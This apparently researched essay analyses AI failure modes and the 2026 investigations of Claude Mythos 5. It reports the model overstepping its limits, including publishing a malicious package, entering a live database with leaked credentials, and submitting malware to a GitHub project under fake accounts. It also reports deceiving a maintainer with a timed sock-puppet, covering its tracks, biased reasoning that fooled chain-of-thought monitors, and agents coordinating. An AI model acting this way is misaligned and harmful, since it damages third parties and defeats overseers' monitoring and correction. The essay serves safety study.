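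RobertM, who wrote the critique, argued that the paper had assumed there were no schemers, meaning models that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. This is right if the researchers measure that outcome. If a model uses a different bug each time to delay a project, measuring the delay would show bias, but measuring which tests fail could show mostly variance. As RobertM told another defender of the paper, a schemer that behaves well whenever it is under test would produce no errors to analyse.

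Measuring bias also requires a target, such as the right answer to a multiple-choice question or the required result of a software test. It is hard to define a target for an open-ended task. When Hägele and colleagues let models answer the safety questions in their own words, they could measure how much the answers varied but not their bias. An investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, but does not know what the goal is, has the same difficulty.

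### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Much of the criticism concerned how far the results apply to more powerful systems. The paper had predicted that future failures would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody had trained for. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* observed that the paper's claim about unpredictable failure was about to enter AI governance discussions and needed closer scrutiny. RobertM objected that the paper defined "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but drew conclusions that relied on the everyday one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent by the paper's definition, but it would hardly ever make a mistake and could still carry out a long plan very competently.

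Sohl-Dickstein thought such a model would be much less worrying than one with high bias, because any goal it pursued against its training would differ between copies and over time. He also defended the findings on size, saying that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two were the artificial task and the survey of people's impressions, and both are weaker evidence about large language models than the mixed results from the models themselves.

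He did apologise for the blog post that accompanied the paper, calling parts of it sloppy, and the team revised it. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Another co-author, replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured.

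The same co-author pointed out that the team had not studied whether errors within one run are related, which matters when someone is looking for intent. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) explains that each piece of text a model draws at random becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If an unlucky draw early in a task leads a model to write that a folder is disposable, it may spend the next fifty steps deleting files and explaining why. Someone who read only that run could easily mistake the deletions for a plan, although most other runs would contain nothing like them.

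High variance can also have several causes. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that has lost track of an instruction, one that never looked for information it needed, and one whose values are wrong. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the harmful step, then giving the model an easy way to ask for information. A failure that persists after both changes would be more likely to reflect the model's values. The paper predicts that most failures would disappear, but it includes no experiment.

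### When copies of a model agree

Companies often run many copies of a model at once. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes in the same circumstances, much as validators run by one operator can all fail together. If several copies do the same harmful thing, that is only weak evidence that they coordinated.

For example, suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of all its runs, but in 30% of runs when a deadline is close. Ten copies work separately on tasks with close deadlines, and three take the shortcut. An investigator who used the 1% figure would calculate that three or more of the ten would do this by chance only about once in 8,800 cases. With the correct figure of 30%, the probability is 62%. Even if at least three of ten coordinated copies would always take the shortcut, the likelihood ratio in favor of coordination would be only about 1.6.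 The mistake is similar to the one in the de Berk case, where the null model gave every shift the same chance of an incident.

Different models often make the same errors, so using several helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. A Google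 model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of the fifteen was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shen and Yao had more success with a panel of three different models, which they consulted only when a small model changed its answer while reasoning. On one reading test this raised accuracy from 59% to 66%. The panel included much larger models than the small one, so some of the gain may have come from their greater ability rather than their independence.

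Shared errors also make it less effective to have machines check each other. Four machines can tolerate one Byzantine fault, but four copies of a model may all go wrong on the same input, and a vote among them would then confirm the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This was especially noticeable with models from the same company. An investigator who asks a second model whether the first one's behaviour was reasonable may get a favourable answer because the second model would have made the same mistake.

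Better evidence of coordination would be behaviour that depends on contact between the copies, such as one copy disabling an alarm just after another asks it to. Developers can test for this by rerunning the task with the communication channel cut. If the copies still take the same shortcut at the same rate, they did not need to communicate to do so. They could still be harmful, because copies that pursue the same unwanted goal could work towards it without exchanging messages.

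## The 2026 investigations of Claude Mythos 5

Two incidents in 2026 led to the most thorough attempts so far to diagnose an AI model's behaviour by rerunning it with something changed. In both, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets on the internet during a security test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers this model only by invitation, for defensive security work. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both wanted to know whether the model had mistaken real targets for part of an exercise. The model's written reasoning suggested it had, but the experiments mostly undermined that explanation.

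### Two exercises on the real internet

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic ran one whose instructions described a fictional company and wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

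According to Anthropic's detailed assessment, published in September 2026, the model next read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered a package of that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one and wait for the employee's computer to install it. Most of the run's 1,881 actions went into getting a PyPI account. The model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, and finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

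PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside computers had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

The other incident happened between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run.

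In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it wrongly connected with the exercise. It created an account, submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The model denied this and used a second fake account to support its denial. The maintainer never accepted the code.

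### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic disclosed the PyPI incident on 30 July, together with two involving other Claude models, and described them as "closer to operational failures". In its chain of thought, Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. If so, the test environment was the main thing to fix.

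In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its new diagnosis was misalignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits set for it. Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

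Investigators in Illinois wrongly inferred an attack from an accurate login record. Anthropic made the opposite mistake when it inferred an innocent error from an accurate record of what the model had written. A chain of thought shows the reasons a model gave, but those reasons may not have caused its actions.

### The same evidence in and out of context

The chain of thought contains moments of doubt. At action 81, long before it published anything, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading malware to the real PyPI would not be acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

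Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence for what it was. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, without the preceding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled results as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 270, so the comparison seems to cover only some of the 1,881 actions.)

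The difference between 79% and 1% somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies a question that the original model had to raise unprompted. But even among the results the original model commented on, it called fewer than 2% real.

Unlike the copies, the original model also had a legitimate reason for doubt, since it had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access. Suppose this justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic result was four times as likely on the real internet. Four independent results would then make the real internet more likely, at odds of 256 to 99, and the model saw far more than four. The results were not independent, since an elaborate simulation would make them all look real. But such a simulation would have needed convincing copies of payment sites, email providers and a security company's database, which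 is a lot to build for one exercise. When real security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as a scripted part of the simulation.

### Asking the model what it was doing

Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and collected its answers. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible effect. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

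It then rose to about 40% immediately after the second *compaction*, without any obvious new evidence. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so software periodically compacts the history by replacing it with a summary. The timing of the rise suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the history was worded, which makes them a poor guide to any settled belief.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the share admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when talking to people. That may be right, but the word "private" could also have prompted a more confessional style, since people in the stories and letters that models learn from tend to confide in private. Researchers could test this by asking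 the "private" questions in runs where the targets really were simulated. If admissions doubled there too, the extra ones would not be evidence of suppressed knowledge.

When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the probability that its target was real at 5%. After the questioner pointed out that it had said it would not attack a real target, it lowered the figure to 1–2% without any new evidence. Anthropic argued that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may construct an answer each time it is asked and have no stable belief to report.

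### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

In *resampling*, investigators return to a saved point in the run, edit the evidence the model has seen, and let the model continue many times. They then compare how often it does something with and without the edit, so they do not have to rely on the model's statements about itself. PeerReview instead looks for a single mismatch.

Anthropic chose two points, one where the model was exploring its connections and one, at action 67, where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. At action 67, with added evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about the same as without the edit. Evidence that the internet was fake also had no clear effect on its actions.

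This is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If the model had acted because it believed its targets were simulated, casting doubt on that belief should have made it act less often. In one rerun, it wrote that PyPI looked like the real site or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The model did respond to unambiguous evidence. When Anthropic added a line to the results stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never tried to upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated site where it could upload it. A model that wanted to harm real companies would have had no reason to behave this way.

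Anthropic suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the point of action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
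| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own work cancelled more than half of the reminder's effect, so a developer who puts the rules only at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns should not expect them to stay as effective.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. In longer reruns, a Claude model invented the responses of outside systems, and these may have been unrealistic. The reruns also kept the earlier part of the original run, so some of the bad behaviour may have been a continuation of it. Other AI models classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

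Reruns can also correct an overly favourable impression of a model. In one of the other incidents, an internal research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run was partly luck. If each further block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would take more than 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped.

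### Signals inside the model

Anthropic then looked at the model's internal activity while it was writing. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns this activity into a description in ordinary words. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. Using another tool, Anthropic found internal signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

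These results could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool's output sometimes includes made-up details. Anthropic also gives no matching figure for runs in which the environment really was simulated, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for the 19%.

The same tool described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. Anthropic pointed out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

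For the research model, Anthropic compared two groups of answers. It found the signal in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on, and in none of the answers in which it stopped. If the second group was the 15 remaining answers from the same experiment, the comparison provides almost no evidence, because a signal that appears in 1 of every 21 answers would be missing from a set of 15 about half the time anyway. Anthropic called the internal evidence weak.

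### Sixteen corrections and an instruction not to attack

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to the GitHub attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They started with the summary that compaction produced just before the model submitted its malicious code. They first removed misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, and then added up to 16 corrections. These stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the exercise's scope, and that the attack would have real consequences. Mythos 5 resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of correction, while software with no internet access simulated the outside world.

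After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its actions did not change. With all 16 corrections in place, it continued the attack in every run, either by preparing further steps or by carrying them out. In terms of error-incoherence, this behavior is almost pure bias, but that is not evidence of a motive.

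Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the model to leave the maintainers alone and undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction clearly worked much better than the facts did, but it conflicted with the rest of the summary, which still listed parts of the GitHub attack among the next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on scope would normally appear in the model's instructions rather than in a summary.

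Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in circumstances where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5, three other Claude models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

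Asking the question may create part of the gap, because it prompts the model to consider harm when it otherwise might not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A model able to recognize that an action is harmful can still take it because nothing in the task prompts it to consider the harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence barely helps distinguish an AI maintainer from a human one. In some answers, the model argued circularly that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise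 had to be solvable. In 12% of answers, it treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation.

The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The list may be slightly unfair to Mythos 5 if the researchers found many of the types in its answers, but that would not explain why they saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real.

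The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Opus 5 to judge, by the likelihood ratio alone, whether the results Mythos 5 had seen supported this. Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

### One hundred staged scenarios

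To find out whether the GitHub attack was an isolated event, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as in the original incident. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
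|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last column matters for interpreting the lower scores. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but if obstacles stopped it, it might try where the attack was easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its figure may also be too low.

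Mythos 5.1 seems a great improvement on Mythos 5, but the newer Claude models also showed more *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that they are, or may be, under test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. A model that suspects such a test may behave well only for that reason. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

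For awareness of being tested to explain the whole difference in attack rates, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. This assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. Awareness that high is possible, especially since a model may not write down every suspicion. If researchers found that Mythos 5.1 suspected a test much less often, its training would have to account for some of the improvement.

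Anthropic's own recreation of the PyPI incident is less encouraging. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, far above their rates in AISI's scenarios. In every such run they first stated, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would have done on the real internet. A model that correctly recognises a simulation harms nobody by attacking, but Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated when it was not.

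This difficulty was most extreme with GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. They cite OpenAI's finding that models sometimes describe their surroundings as simulated during ordinary internal use.

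### Concealment

Anthropic wrote that in the incidents it assessed in September, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. AISI, by contrast, found that after the student's public warning, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. XenoSpectrum reports that the model called the malicious code an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add it again.

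The second fake account is the clearest evidence of deliberate deception. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The model planned to post the supporting comment a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The delay made sense only for its effect on a reader, so it is hard to call this an accident. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself found severe overreach and dishonesty.

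The lack of a cover-up in the PyPI run is weak evidence that the model was more honest there, because nobody challenged it and it had little occasion to lie about what it had done. The GitHub run would also have looked less deceptive if the student had not spoken up, although it already involved false identities.

Mythos 5 tried to deceive the programmers who could block its code. It wrote its plans in a chain of thought that AISI could read, so there is little sign that it was hiding from its evaluators. Some authorised security exercises also normally involve deceiving people. The cover-up therefore proves that the model deliberately misled the reviewers, but does not show whether it believed they were real people. The model was an adversary to the maintainer and the student in Wiener's sense, because it changed its methods in response to them.

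AISI's incident also included evidence of coordination, which was missing in the cases where several copies merely behaved alike. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic found no coordination in its incidents, each of which involved one copy working alone.

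### Four readings of the same behaviour

One interpretation is that the tests were mostly to blame. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. Some of AISI's exercises also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. The behavior of Anthropic's research model also supports this interpretation. When Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning an exercise it could no longer complete, it used the command every time, within four turns of its target going down.

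A better set-up would have prevented both incidents, but the set-up does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's staged exercises and Opus 5 in 1%. AISI also reported that the agent sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Avižienis and colleagues would call the open connection a vulnerability, because it let another fault do harm.

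Biased reasoning describes that other fault better because it accounts for the one-sided arguments and for the difference between judging evidence in and out of context. It also matters in practice because developers use AI models to read other models' chains of thought and report misconduct. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this kind would have missed the PyPI attack, since the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour. But biased reasoning cannot be the whole cause of the attacks, because Mythos 5 often continued in conditions where it would have said, if asked, that the target was real. Some of its arguments may have been by-products of a course of action it was already following.

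Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training generalised unevenly, working when someone asked a direct question but less well in the middle of a long, difficult task. This fits the gap between the model's answers and its actions, and how quickly the effect of Anthropic's reminders faded. They also suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion helped complete the task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training records. Anthropic had access and found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as it went on. That counts against the simplest version of the idea, in which the rewards steadily taught the model to deceive itself. Anthropic found no single root cause, though adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the bias.

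The remaining explanation is intent. Mythos 5 pursued the flag deliberately by the standard applied earlier to the deleted log file, because it changed its actions to whatever might work. When one email provider refused it, it tried another, and when a reviewer objected, it invented a supporter. It does not seem to have tried to harm real people. In the PyPI reruns, it gave up its original route once a line in the results stated that the host was real, and in AISI's reruns, an explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped it. But weaker evidence of a real target hardly changed its actions, and with all 16 of AISI's corrections in place, it continued every time, even though the summary stated that the attack would affect real people. It resembled an operator who breaks safety rules to get a job done and does not look closely at who might be hurt.

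### Words for what a model believes

Some researchers object to describing models in such terms. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They saw the same weaknesses in the AI research and warned against mental language that the evidence does not justify.

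The investigations of Mythos 5 answer part of this criticism. The teams compared edited with unedited evidence over many runs and several models, so their main findings don't rest on one alarming transcript. But both teams illustrated their reports with selected quotations, and words such as "reckless" and "motivated" suggest more than the experiments measured. Järviniemi and colleagues put "motivated reasoning" in quotation marks, and said that the model was probably motivated to complete its task but that this was difficult to analyse.

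"Belief" is the least useful of these words here. People usually infer a belief from what someone says unprompted, how they answer questions and what they do, and in most people these roughly agree. In Mythos 5 they did not agree. It wrote that the maintainer was simulated, could answer that the maintainer was real, and attacked in either case. There may be no answer to which of these it truly believed. The experimental result is more useful to a developer when stated without the word "belief". Evidence changed what the model said much more than what it did, while a recent, explicit instruction changed both.

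The word "deceived" is easier to defend, because the timing of the second account depended on how a reader would interpret it. That is a fact about the model's behaviour, regardless of what, if anything, the model experienced.

A related safeguard, used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues (2026), is to default to mundane error when an incident could be either a mistake or something worse. This makes sense for counting incidents from incomplete public reports, since models make ordinary mistakes far more often than they scheme. It is less suitable for deciding when to stop investigating. Anthropic's July diagnosis was in effect a mundane one, and the experiments contradicted it. The diagnosis that replaced it was that the model reasons towards whatever lets it continue, which is neither an ordinary slip nor a secret plan, so a rule with only those two categories would misclassify it.

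### The missing independent reviews

Anthropic trained the model and AISI designed one of the tests, so each had an interest in how the blame was divided. Both arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which METR can ask to extend, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. AISI is giving METR access to its transcripts.

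Neither review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but it based that review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and had less access than the new agreement provides. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI run, so outside researchers can check the company's interpretation of that incident. For the GitHub attack, they have only the excerpts and the edited summary in AISI's reports.
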